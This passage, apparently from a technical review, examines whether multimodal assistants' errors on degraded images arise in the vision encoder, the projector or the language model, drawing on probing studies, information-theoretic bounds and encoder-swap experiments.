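# Whether multimodal assistants' failures on degraded images begin in the vision encoder or the language model

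## How a multimodal assistant turns a picture into an answer

A multimodal assistant is a program that accepts pictures and text and replies in text. People use such programs to read receipts, describe photographs and answer questions about charts. Most open assistants, whose internals anyone can download and inspect, consist of three neural networks that run in sequence. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A much smaller network, the projector, converts those lists into a form the language model can process. The language model then uses the converted lists and the user's question to write the answer.

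When a picture is blurry, noisy or heavily compressed, the answers get worse, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the encoder loses the visual detail. Others think the detail survives but the language model fails to use it, or that the projector distorts it on the way to the language model. A strong language model may also make up for some of what a weak encoder misses. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what each part does, who trained it and on what data.

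### One blurry photograph, step by step

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a whippet, a slim racing dog that looks like a small greyhound. The photograph is blurry because the camera shook. They ask LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model from 2023, "What breed is this dog?"

LLaVA-1.5's encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) specifies that this version takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all. One patch might cover the tip of the dog's ear, and another a bit of lawn. The encoder starts with one vector (a list of numbers) per patch and updates the vectors over many layers, each of which passes information between patches. By the end, the vector for the ear patch also contains information about the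 head next to it and the grass behind.

The projector then converts these vectors one at a time into vectors of the length that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the projector was a single matrix that multiplied each encoder vector. For LLaVA-1.5, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with two layers and a simple non-linear function between them. The projector's outputs are called visual tokens. The language model receives the 576 visual tokens here and the words of the question in one input sequence.

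The language model then generates the answer the way it generates any other text. It computes a probability for every word piece in its vocabulary, outputs one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In the invented case it writes "greyhound", which is wrong, and nothing in the answer shows which part of the system caused the error.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, put the pipeline into a notation that, slightly shortened, looks like this:

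- v = E(image), where E is the vision encoder and v the list of encoder features, one vector per patch;
- h = P(v), where P is the projector and h the list of visual tokens;
- answer = M(h, question), where M is the language model.

The question enters only in the last line, so in this design the encoder E processes the image of the whippet the same way whether the user asks about the breed or the weather. It cannot process the ears in more detail when the question depends on them.

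### Which parts learn together

Developers usually start with a pretrained vision encoder and a pretrained language model, and train only the projector from scratch.

Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they kept the weights of the encoder and the language model fixed and trained only the projector, on about 595,000 captioned pictures. In the second, they trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and replies about pictures. The CLIP encoder stayed fixed in both stages, so LLaVA inherited whatever CLIP had or had not learned about blurry images.

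Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, still describe a fixed encoder with a trainable projector and language model as the typical arrangement. They explain that training the encoder as well takes careful tuning, can be unstable, and makes encoders hard to compare fairly. However, they skip LLaVA's separate projector stage because earlier work had found it more efficient to train a new projector and the language model together from the start.

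Alibaba's Qwen-VL models are trained differently. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's developers first trained the encoder with a CLIP-style objective, then trained the encoder, projector and language model together. For the next generation, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the team started from an existing encoder, SigLIP-2, and trained it further on pictures of varying size. They next trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens, and then all three parts together on roughly two trillion more.

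Qwen3-VL is also more complicated than h = P(v). Its main projector merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one visual token. With the 16-pixel patches that *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists for the 2B version, each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 14 by 14 in LLaVA-1.5. A mechanism called DeepStack also takes features from three levels of the encoder, passes them through separate projectors, and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. Someone who inspects only the visual tokens at the language model's input will miss these features.

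Its successor, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, keeps a similar encoder and an initial projector but drops DeepStack, according to *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026), which compares the two generations. It retains these parts even though Alibaba Cloud's announcement calls it a "native vision-language model" and Qwen's model card mentions "early fusion training on multimodal tokens". *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), which builds on Qwen3.5, likewise describes training on interleaved text, images and video from the outset. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) already lists scores for a later version, Qwen3.6. Outside Alibaba, the very large scientific model in *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) also has the classic layout, with an encoder trained on about 300 million image-text pairs followed by a small projector.

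These differences affect how easily a researcher can trace a failure to the encoder. A LLaVA-type model uses an off-the-shelf encoder, so a researcher can test it separately and know that the assistant contains the same one. In a Qwen-type model, the encoder and the language model have adapted to each other over a great deal of data, which makes it harder to attribute a failure to the encoder alone. Closed models allow neither kind of test. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) left out GPT-4V and Gemini because the study required access to the models' internal vectors.

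### Two kinds of error

Researchers who study degraded images mostly create them by adding noise, blur, compression or artificial weather to ordinary photographs with known answers. The changes leave the right answer the same, so a blurred photograph of a whippet should still be identified as a whippet. Chandhok and colleagues, for instance, used four types of noise, two types of blur, and snow. Benchmarks usually grade the severity of these changes from 1 (barely visible) to 5 (drastic).

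A model's accuracy on degraded images reflects both its clean deficit, the share of questions it gets wrong on the original images, and its degradation drop, the accuracy it loses when those images are degraded. LLaVA-1.5 named the main object correctly in 90.2% of Chandhok and colleagues' original photographs and in 87.4% of the degraded ones, averaged over the seven treatments. Its clean deficit is therefore 9.8 points and its degradation drop is 2.8 points.

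One part of the pipeline can cause most of the first and hardly any of the second. In another invented example, suppose the assistant is asked to name the breed in 100 photographs of dogs, sharp and then blurry. Suppose also that we could see in how many cases the encoder's features still carry the breed, and that the model never gets a breed right by luck.

| Invented example, 100 photographs | Sharp | Blurry |
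|---|---|---|
| Features carry the breed, answer right | 60 | 45 |
| Features carry the breed, answer wrong | 35 | 25 |
| Features do not carry the breed, answer wrong | 5 | 30 |

The model makes 40 errors on sharp pictures. In 35 of them, the encoder's features identify the breed but the language model still gets it wrong, perhaps because it never learned to connect those features with the names of rare breeds. Blur adds 15 errors, all because the features no longer identify the breed. The encoder therefore accounts for the entire drop from blur, even though the language model causes most of the errors on sharp pictures. Looking only at the 55 errors on blurry pictures would obscure this difference.

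If the language model in this example were repaired so that it named every breed that the features carry, accuracy would rise from 60 to 95 on sharp pictures and from 45 to 70 on blurry ones. The degradation drop would grow from 15 points to 25, even though the assistant had improved on both. A small drop can therefore mean that the language model was already failing on the pictures that the blur spoiled, even when they were sharp.

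BLIP-2, an older assistant, named the object correctly in 38.0% of the original photographs and 38.2% of the degraded ones, while the score on a test of its encoder's features fell from 98.0% to 95.2%. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the answers look stable because so little of the visual information reached them even with the original photographs.

Encoders also have weaknesses that image degradation doesn't cause. The same team tested whether LLaVA-1.5's encoder features could be used to tell if one object was left of, right of, above or below another in undegraded synthetic pictures. Accuracy was only about 50%, where guessing gives 25%.

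### Where the whippet can get lost

Information can be lost before any network processes the image. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels, and when it is severe enough, it removes the outline of the ears from the file. Shrinking a large photograph to fit the encoder's input size has a similar effect. If a careful person could not name the breed from the picture that enters the encoder, the error is only weak evidence of a fault in E, P or M.

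Even when the pixels contain a detail, the encoder may fail to carry it into v. Training on captions does little to make an encoder keep details that captions seldom mention. Later stages have no access to detail missing from v, which is why Fan and colleagues treat the encoder as setting an upper limit. The projector can blur distinctions that v contained, or put them in a form the language model can't use. A projector that merges four vectors into one can also lose distinctions in the merge.

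The language model comes last. It may give the relevant visual tokens too little weight. It may also fall back on its language prior, the answer it would be most likely to give without the picture. If "greyhound" is far more common than "whippet" in its training text, a faint visual signal for "whippet" may not be enough to change the answer.

Most of these cases are either representation failures, in which the model errs because its internal vectors lack the evidence, or utilization failures, in which it errs even though the vectors contain the evidence. Much of the dispute is about how many errors on degraded images are of each kind. Researchers can't tell from the answer alone, so they need ways to examine the model's internals.

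### Tools for finding the loss

The most common tool is the linear probe. Chandhok and colleagues run labelled pictures through the model, collect the vectors at one point in the pipeline, average them for each picture and train a simple classifier to predict the label. If the classifier does well on new pictures, the label can be read from the vectors at that point. The team placed probes after the encoder, after the projector and at the output of the language model. On clean photographs of dog breeds, probes were 91.9% accurate on LLaVA-1.5's encoder features and 88.7% accurate on its visual tokens, but the model's written answers were right only 19.9% of the time. Most of this loss arises after the projector.

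A probe could learn the task itself rather than find the answer in the vectors. To check, the team shuffled the labels and retrained the probe. For a sister model, LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy on the encoder's features fell from 97.3% to 10.4% on everyday objects, so the probe was not just memorising. Even a sound probe shows only that a fact can be decoded at some point in the model, not whether the language model uses it.

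The logit lens is a way to interpret a model's internal vectors as words. A language model's last step turns its final vector into a score for every word piece in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the top-scoring words. Fan and colleagues used a similar method on the visual tokens, comparing each one with the model's table of word vectors and keeping the nearest words. For the whippet, the right patches would ideally give words like "dog" or "ear". Only some of the words Fan and colleagues decoded were related to the image. This result is ambiguous, because a visual token can be useful to the language model without resembling any single word.

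Exchanging one part of an assistant resembles an ordinary experiment. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla changed only the encoder and kept the same language model, training data, settings and random seed. In their strictest comparison, every encoder also produced 196 visual tokens from pictures of the same size. But a projector fitted to one encoder's vectors does not work with another's, so the projector and the language model have to be trained again after each exchange. This makes the comparison less controlled, because it is between separately trained assistants.

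Component swaps also need to be tested on degraded images. While developing LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues made one change at a time. Moving to a higher-resolution encoder barely changed the score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended conversation about images (30.8 before, 30.3 after). Nearly doubling the size of the language model raised it from 31.1 to 36.1. This is decent evidence that the language model mattered more for that test, but nobody had degraded the images, so it helps explain errors on clean images and leaves open which component causes the further drop on degraded ones.

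The blind baseline is the accuracy a model reaches without the picture. Chandhok and colleagues gave the questions and answer options to Vicuna, the text-only model from which LLaVA-1.5's language model comes. On everyday objects, Vicuna scored 8.7% and LLaVA-1.5 with the picture scored 90.2%, where chance is 6.6%. The gap was much narrower on dog breeds, where Vicuna scored 11.6% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 19.9%. The team had picked datasets on which guessing rarely works, and a blind model can score higher on questions about ordinary scenes. Fan and colleagues instead gave language models a perfect description of the scene as a grid of text. Most named the object almost every time, but none gave its coordinates correctly more than about 5% of the time. Since the models received only text, a vision encoder could not have caused these errors.

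As images degrade, accuracy falls towards the blind baseline rather than zero, so the baseline also affects how large a drop looks. If a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 45% as the images blur, and it would score 40% with no image, the blur has removed three quarters of what the images contributed.

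## The view that the vision encoder loses the information

Researchers who blame the encoder point out that the language model receives only visual tokens, not pixels. If a blurred whippet and a blurred greyhound produce the same features, the language model may often guess the breed correctly, but it cannot recover the difference by reasoning.

### Why the features set a ceiling

The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, expresses this point exactly. It uses mutual information, written I(Y; X), which measures in bits how much X reduces the uncertainty about Y. For example, if two answers are equally likely, a picture that settles which one is right supplies one bit. Under the inequality, no processing of X can increase the information it carries about Y.

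For an assistant, let Y be the right answer, X the picture, Q the question and A the answer the assistant gives. As before, v stands for the encoder's features and h for the visual tokens. Then

I(Y; A | Q) ≤ I(Y; h | Q) ≤ I(Y; v | Q) ≤ I(Y; X | Q)

where "| Q" means "given the question". The encoder computes v from X alone, so v can't contain evidence about the breed that X lacked. The projector computes h from v alone. The language model computes A from h and Q, plus some random sampling that has nothing to do with the breed. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves a similar chain for language models in general, then divides by the total uncertainty about the answer to get a ceiling that holds for every possible model.

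The formula includes Q because the question can itself provide evidence. For example, a question about "my rescue dog from the racetrack" makes it more likely that the dog is a greyhound. *MIRL* (2026) also conditions on the question, but applies the inequality to a later bottleneck, the description of the picture that a model writes before it reasons. The bound is only an analogy there because the visual tokens, unlike the pixels, remain in the model's input after it has written the description.

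The formula also requires v to include everything that reaches the language model. For Qwen3-VL, v must include both the encoder's final features and the extra ones that DeepStack adds.

*Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) states that the best possible classifier working from features has an expected loss from errors at least as high as that of the best one working from the image. Take 1,000 blurred photographs, half of whippets and half of greyhounds. Suppose the features identify the breed in 600 of them and carry no information about it in the other 400. The best possible language model gets all 600 right and, on average, 200 of the other 400 by guessing, so its expected accuracy is 80%. A larger language model or a longer chain of reasoning can't raise that accuracy.

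An unbalanced set of photographs can raise a model's accuracy without making its features more informative. If 320 of the 400 uninformative photographs showed greyhounds, a model that always guessed "greyhound" on them would reach 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92%. The extra 12 points would come from the language prior.

*Position* (2025), a paper about models that reason in text over features they have already extracted, gives the strongest form of the argument. If two images that need different answers produce identical vectors, no computation on the text side can answer both correctly. But the paper divides the loss into an encoding gap and a projection gap, so its bound covers the encoder and the projector together.

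Hardly anyone disputes the inequality itself. The dispute is about how far degradation lowers the ceiling in practice.

### What degradation does inside an encoder

Researchers can test CLIP without a language model that writes answers, because CLIP can classify pictures on its own. It computes one vector for the picture and one for each caption in a list, such as "a photo of a whippet", and picks the caption with the most similar vector. *BATCLIP* (2024) tested several versions of CLIP's encoder this way and found high accuracy on clean images and notably lower accuracy on degraded ones. In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) report an average accuracy of 39.6% at severity 5 on ImageNet-C, a standard set of degraded photographs with 1,000 classes. Their encoder used 14-pixel patches, like the one in LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy was 27.4% under Gaussian noise and 53.5% under pixelation.

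Bao and colleagues also measured how the vectors change. Between-class variance is the average squared distance from each class's mean vector to the overall mean, so it is large when classes such as whippets and greyhounds lie far apart. Within-class variance measures how widely the vectors of one class scatter around their own mean. Both shrank as severity rose, for all 15 kinds of degradation. On CIFAR-100-C, a set of small pictures, between-class variance correlated with accuracy at 0.98 and within-class variance at 0.86 across 76 settings (15 degradations at five severities each, plus the clean pictures). On two other datasets, the between-class correlation was 0.95 and 0.93.

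They explain the shrinkage by supposing that the encoder represents the degradation along with the content. In their simplified model, each vector has a part for the class, a part for irrelevant content such as the background, and parts for the degradation that grow with the severity s. CLIP rescales every vector to length 1, so as the degradation parts grow, the others must shrink. The between-class variance then approaches

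|μ|² / (|μ|² + d_irr + s²(|δ|² + d_noise))

where μ is the class part, d_irr the amount of irrelevant content, δ the systematic shift (every picture turning foggy, say) and d_noise the random part. With |μ|² = 4, d_irr = 6 and |δ|² + d_noise = 2, the variance is 0.40 on clean pictures, 0.33 at s = 1 and 0.14 at s = 3.

This supports a weaker claim than that the encoder loses the information. In the model, the class part of the vectors shrinks relative to the rest but never disappears, and a classifier trained to read that part alone would still name every class correctly at any severity. The theorem therefore describes dilution, which makes comparison with fixed caption vectors less accurate. Real encoders may lose information as well, but a correlation between variance and accuracy can't distinguish loss from dilution. The variances also describe the single vector that CLIP computes for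 a whole picture, whereas LLaVA-1.5's language model receives 576 visual tokens.

In *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) ran original pictures and compressed copies through CLIP and computed the cosine similarity of matching patch vectors at every layer (1 means that two vectors point the same way). Similarity declined slowly through the shallow and middle layers, dropped sharply at the start of the deep layers, and partly recovered by the end. InternViT, the encoder in the InternVL2 assistant, showed the same pattern, as did SigLIP, except that it had two sharp drops.

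The team thinks the sharp drop occurs where the encoder combines fine detail with the content of the whole scene. That would fit their results on complete assistants, where compression hurt counting more than reading large print or understanding the overall scene. In one example, an assistant still identified strawberries and read a word in a compressed picture but miscounted the strawberries.

The partial recovery shows that similarity doesn't measure information. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so the last layers can't contain more information about the original picture than the layers where similarity was lowest. The final vectors probably look more alike because they mostly represent the gist of the scene, which compression preserved. Liu, Jia and colleagues left the language model out of this analysis because they consider the encoder the "sole gateway" for visual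 information. They assume that the encoder's output limits what the language model can learn about an image. Their measurements show that compression changes the encoder's features, but not how much it reduces the information available to the language model.

Encoders also differ in how well they withstand the same degradation. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) compared three encoders trained on images and captions, CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, on six kinds of images, including X-rays and satellite photographs. A language model chose degradations suited to each kind. Among other things, they measured how often a degradation changed the predicted label, which can be done without knowing the correct label. CLIP was the most robust overall and ALIGN the least, while SigLIP did better on some kinds of images. Among the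 versions of CLIP, larger encoders held up better, and smaller patches and higher resolution helped on some kinds of images.

Differences between encoders on the same pictures come from the encoders or from the text networks paired with them. The label measure is rough, though, because a wrong label can also change to the right one.

### Loss in the picture and loss in the encoder

In the example with the 80% ceiling, the features of 400 photographs carried no information about the breed. Suppose a perfect encoder could identify the breed from the pixels in 100 of those. Then the encoder discarded the information in those 100, and blur had already removed it from the other 300. Replacing the encoder with the perfect one would raise the ceiling to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%, and no encoder could raise it further.

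The same division works in bits. Write X′ for the degraded picture and v′ for its features. The loss between the sharp picture and the degraded features is

I(Y; X | Q) − I(Y; v′ | Q) = [I(Y; X | Q) − I(Y; X′ | Q)] + [I(Y; X′ | Q) − I(Y; v′ | Q)]

The first bracket is the evidence that degradation removed from the picture, and the second is the evidence that the encoder discarded. An encoder discards some evidence from sharp pictures too, so only the increase in the second bracket contributes to the degradation drop. Suppose a sharp picture carries 1 bit and its features 0.9, while the blurred picture carries 0.7 and its features 0.4. Blur has then reduced the information in the features by 0.5 bits. The picture's own loss accounts for 0.3 of these, and the other 0.2 come from the encoder, whose loss grew from 0.1 to 0.3.

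Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, make a similar distinction for whole assistants. They tested nine models on more than a million images compressed with 11 methods, and divided the drop in performance into an information gap, caused by evidence missing from the files, and a generalisation gap. They argue that only the generalisation gap can be reduced. A single small adaptor they trained improved performance on compressed images by 10% to 30%, so at least that much of the drop did not come from missing evidence. The generalisation gap concerns the whole assistant, however, so this gain alone doesn't show that the fault is in the encoder.

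Generative compression methods, which fill in plausible detail when they rebuild a picture, show the information gap clearly. They kept the general content well at low file sizes but did badly on tests of reading text. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the drop on OCRBench, a text-reading test, was 662 points with the generative method StableCodec and 87 with ELIC, which aims for accurate pixels. On GQA, a test with questions about everyday scenes, the two drops were nearly equal, at 4.8 and 5.0. Each figure summarises the drop over several file sizes. StableCodec's smaller files may explain part of the difference on text, but if a method has drawn the wrong letter, a better encoder cannot recover the right one.

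A researcher can separate loss in the pixels from loss in the encoder by adapting the encoder to the degraded pictures without changing the pictures. Any information that becomes readable must already have been in the pixels. *Mint* adapts CLIP in this way without using the correct labels. For each small batch of pictures, it treats CLIP's own predictions as provisional labels and adjusts the weights of the encoder's normalisation layers by one step to move the provisional classes further apart. It also shifts each class's caption vector towards the average vector of the pictures predicted to be in that class.

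| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | CLIP, accuracy | CLIP with *Mint*, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 27.4% | 33.0% |
| Defocus blur | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Glass blur | 25.3% | 37.2% |
| Elastic warping | 30.3% | 43.9% |
| JPEG compression | 42.2% | 54.6% |
| Average of all 15 degradations | 39.6% | 47.0% |

The average rose by 7.4 points here, and by 8.3 and 12.0 points on the two CIFAR sets that Bao and colleagues also used. Since the pictures stayed the same, the pixels already contained the evidence for these additional right answers. It is less certain whether the original encoder had discarded that evidence, because *Mint* changes the caption vectors as well as the encoder, and part of the gain could come from undoing the dilution.

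A further control would settle this. The researcher would train a new probe on degraded pictures, using the features of the original encoder. If the probe matched the adapted encoder, the evidence had been in the old features all along. If only the adapted features supported the higher accuracy, the original encoder had discarded it. Errors that remain after adaptation set only an upper limit on the loss in the picture, because a better adaptation might recover more. (How probes behave at each stage of a complete assistant is a separate question.)

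Retraining a whole assistant has helped less. Liu, Jia and colleagues kept the compression method fixed and fine-tuned the assistant on LLaVA's instruction data, but performance barely improved. If that training left CLIP's weights fixed, as LLaVA's own did, the result fits the view that the encoder loses the information, since the other parts couldn't make up for what CLIP had lost. The researchers got much larger gains from a small network that reads the compressed file and adds a correction to the patch vectors where they enter the encoder.

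Another remedy is to restore the picture before encoding it. This can help because a restored picture looks more like the ones the encoder was trained on, although by the data processing inequality it can't contain more evidence about the original than the degraded picture did. *Robust-U1* (2026) describes an assistant trained to restore degraded pictures itself and then reason over both versions. Keeping the degraded version is sensible, since restoration can invent details.

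### The objection that a ceiling is not a score

If the assistant with the 80% ceiling scores 65%, it loses 15 points after the encoder, and raising the ceiling to 85% may not improve its answers.

Many assistants do perform far worse than their encoder features would allow, at least on sharp pictures. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), linear probes on encoder features solved two simple visual tasks, one with pairs of circles and one with line charts, at least 99.47% of the time, while the complete assistants did much worse. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), probes read the positions of data points from the encoders of three assistants with 100% accuracy, but were less accurate on the layers of their language models. Billa (2026) proposes in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* that a language model trained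 mainly on text extracts only the information that lies along text-like directions, so it can access less information than the features carry. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the share of errors that are utilization failures, in which the assistant fails to use information that the features carry.

Defenders of the encoder view can answer that these results explain the deficit on clean images, which need not have the same cause as the drop on degraded ones. A probe's success on circles also does not show that the features would support harder questions about a blurred photograph. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns both camps that differences in what probes can decode from successive layers do not equal the information lost between them.

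Some evidence also suggests that later parts of the model can't always repair what the encoder loses. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) compared LLaVA-OneVision's internal vectors with those of the original SigLIP encoder it was built on. Training the assistant had reduced the visual information in its encoder, as measured after the projector. The language model refined what it received but still fell short of the original SigLIP on three of six probing tasks, all of which involved marking out regions of a picture. This support is only indirect, because the pictures were clean and the measurement included the projector.

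*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compared models with and without a pretrained encoder, also on clean images. On the digits in answers about documents, adding the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only two to three points without it. The encoder helped mainly with layout and especially with reading text, which depends on fine detail that blur and heavy compression can destroy. Several larger public models, including Gemma 4 12B, learn layout without an encoder.

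A numerical example is the best reply to the objection. Suppose an assistant scores 65% on sharp pictures, where the encoder's output sets a ceiling of 95%. Mild blur that lowers the ceiling to 80% need not reduce the assistant's score. Severe blur that lowers the ceiling to 60% must reduce it by at least five points, whichever language model the assistant uses.

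## The view that the language model fails to use what it receives

Many researchers think that assistants score lower than their encoders would allow mainly because the language model fails to use evidence in the visual tokens. If so, a better encoder would not fix most errors.

Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from undegraded images. To explain why performance drops on degraded ones, its defenders must also claim that the language model uses faint evidence less well than clear evidence. Blur would then cause wrong answers even where the visual features still support the right ones.

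### Comparing an assistant with its own encoder

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared assistants with direct readouts of their encoders, which compute an answer from the features by a fixed rule, without a language model. In one task, a picture has a dot on some part of an animal, such as its left leg, and a picture of another animal has four dots labelled A to D. The assistant has to choose the dot that marks the same part. The readout compares the feature vector of the patch under the first dot with those of the patches under the other four, and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity.

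The team used six such tasks, and only the one about depth required training a small network on top of the features. They took four ready-made assistants that combine Vicuna with different encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 (trained on pictures without captions) and a network trained to classify photographs. According to the paper, the developers had trained only the projector, so the encoder inside each assistant was identical to the one the team tested alone. These are the results for CLIP:

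| Task | CLIP readout | Assistant | Assistant, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part on two objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Match a point in two views of a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Pick the closer of two objects | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Pick the picture in the same art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Find the odd object out | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

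The readout beat the assistant in all 24 comparisons, on every task with every encoder. The encoders also ranked differently by readout than by assistant. DINOv2 gave the best readout on five of the six tasks but the best assistant on none. On the task with two views of a scene, its readout scored 81.9% and its assistant 17.0%, while guessing would score 25%. Three widely used assistants whose developers had trained the encoder together with the other parts (InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL) also mostly did worse than their encoders. InternVL was an exception on tasks that its features could not easily support.

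To find the cause, Fu and colleagues ran the readouts on the vectors after the projector and at each layer of the language model. The readouts mostly kept working until the last layer, where some declined sharply, so the evidence had not been lost before then. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* is consistent with this: on matching objects across pictures, the best image vectors inside the language model compared favourably with strong encoders. To test whether the wording of the question caused the failures, Fu and colleagues trained up to ten extra input vectors per task to stand in for a better prompt, which helped only slightly. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, with 16.7 million adjustable parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model helped most on most tasks.

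The encoder's changes could help only if the language model, which was held fixed, already responded to them, so I would not take the last result as proof of where the fault began.

The readouts' task was also easier because their rule included the positions of the dots, while the assistant had to find the dots, read their labels and work out which comparison the question required. After fine-tuning, the language model attended more to the marked points, which suggests that finding them had been part of the difficulty. This is still a failure to use available evidence, but few people ask an assistant to solve puzzles of this kind.

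Chandhok and colleagues used probes to show that most of LLaVA-1.5's loss on dog breeds occurred after the projector, which supports the same view with a more familiar kind of question. Neither study shows what share of an assistant's errors are utilization failures.

### Counting utilization failures

*Encoded but Unused* (October 2026) tries to estimate that share. For every error, let φ be 1 if the model's internal vectors contain enough evidence for the right answer and 0 if they don't. The utilization failure rate is then

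u = P(φ = 1 | the answer is wrong)

and the remaining errors, 1 − u, are representation failures. Nobody can observe φ, so the team built a probe called VELens (Visual Evidence Lens) to estimate it. Suppose the question is "What is the colour of the traffic light?" and the light is red. VELens works in five steps:

1. It takes the visual tokens whose patches lie inside the box that annotators drew around the traffic light.
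2. At every layer of the language model, it applies the logit lens to these tokens, which ranks all the words in the vocabulary.
3. For each token, it computes the share of competing colour words that rank below "red". If "red" beats eight of ten other colours, the score is 0.8.
4. It averages the scores over the box, which gives one number per layer.
5. A simple classifier takes these numbers and decides whether the evidence for "red" is present.

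Ranks suit this purpose because "red" only has to rank above "green", even if "traffic" and "light" rank far above both. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object, and the evidence counts as present only if both probes succeed.

In both models the team studied, the visual tokens come before the question, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the vectors that VELens reads can't depend on the question. They also come from inside the language model, so any visual evidence in them has already passed through the encoder and the projector. But the language model may add its own associations. Patches of a fire engine could favour "red" because text often pairs the two, and the evidence that the probe finds for "red" would then come from the language model rather than the picture.

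The data are 6,074 photographs of crowded scenes, with questions about 11 colours, 15 materials and 5 shapes. The models are LLaVA-1.6-7B, which combines CLIP with the language model Mistral-7B, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The team evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). With the best probe for locating objects, VELens reached 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen.

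### Bounds for an imperfect probe

Because a probe can miss evidence or report evidence that isn't there, the team edited each picture in two ways that leave the right answer the same. One edit emphasises the object by blurring everything around it, and the other weakens it by adding noise inside its bounding box.

In a hypothetical set of 100 errors, the probe detects evidence for the right answer in 60 cases with the original images, 75 after emphasis and 20 after noise.

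For the upper bound, the team assumes that the probe detects evidence in true utilization failures at least as often as in emphasised pictures, where it does so 75% of the time. If there were U utilization failures, the probe would flag at least 0.75 × U of them. It flagged 60 errors in total, so U is at most 60 / 0.75 = 80.

For the lower bound, the team assumes that the probe rejects true representation failures at least as often as it rejects noisy pictures, which it does 80% of the time. If there were R representation failures, the probe would reject at least 0.8 × R of them. It rejected 40 errors, so R is at most 40 / 0.8 = 50, and at least 50 of the 100 errors are utilization failures.

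Theorem 1 states the same reasoning in general. Write d for the share of errors in which the probe finds evidence on the original pictures, d₊ for the share after emphasis and d₋ for the share after noise. Then

1 − (1 − d) / (1 − d₋) ≤ u ≤ d / d₊

The estimates for the real models were high:

| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated utilization failure rate | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| Lower bound | 77.5% | 61.0% |

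The upper bound is not very informative. The formula puts it at about 97%, because emphasis raised the detection rate only from 86.5% to 88.8% in the team's test of the edits on LLaVA.

Both bounds depend on probe dominance, the team's assumption about how the probe behaves. The team argues that this assumption is plausible but doesn't test it, and nobody could test it directly, because it concerns φ. The probe learned to distinguish red lights from lights of other colours. It never saw a labelled example of a red light whose redness the model had failed to encode, which is the case it has to recognise here.

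The published numbers show how badly the assumption would have to fail to overturn the conclusion that most errors are utilization failures. In LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of the errors. If more than half the errors were representation failures, the probe would have to report evidence wrongly in more than two thirds of them (1 − 15.6/50 = 69%). In Qwen, where the probe found no evidence in 30% of the errors, reporting evidence wrongly in 40% of the representation failures would be enough. The conclusion is therefore quite safe for LLaVA and less so for Qwen. The high AUC scores are reassuring but don't settle the question, since they describe test pictures in general and the errors may be harder cases.

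Questions about colour and material also favour the view because, as the team points out, a small patch of a red wooden table can reveal both. Counting objects, comparing them or describing their arrangement takes evidence from several places, and VELens would need to be extended to cover such questions. Compression also damaged counting, among other abilities, in the experiments of Liu, Jia and colleagues.

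### What the noise test suggests about degraded pictures

All the errors behind the 84.4% and 70.0% come from ordinary photographs. The study uses blur only to build the upper bound, blurring the surroundings and leaving the object sharp. It therefore doesn't measure how many errors on blurry photographs are utilization failures.

The noise the team used for the lower bound is more informative about degradation. As they increased it from none to 90%, LLaVA's error rate rose from 39.2% to 74.7%, and the probe's detection rate on the questions LLaVA had originally got wrong fell from 86.5% to 10.4%. Noise of 90% largely destroyed the object. At 30% the object was still identifiable, but the probe found evidence in only about 31% of those errors, a figure calculated backwards from LLaVA's lower bound.

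Under noise, the evidence that the probe can read thus disappears quickly. This suggests that many of the additional errors on noisy pictures are representation failures, even though most errors on clean pictures are not. The inference is uncertain because the team trained the probe on clean pictures. Noise may have changed the form of some evidence without removing it, so that the probe missed evidence a better-adapted language model would detect.

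### Making the model attend to the evidence

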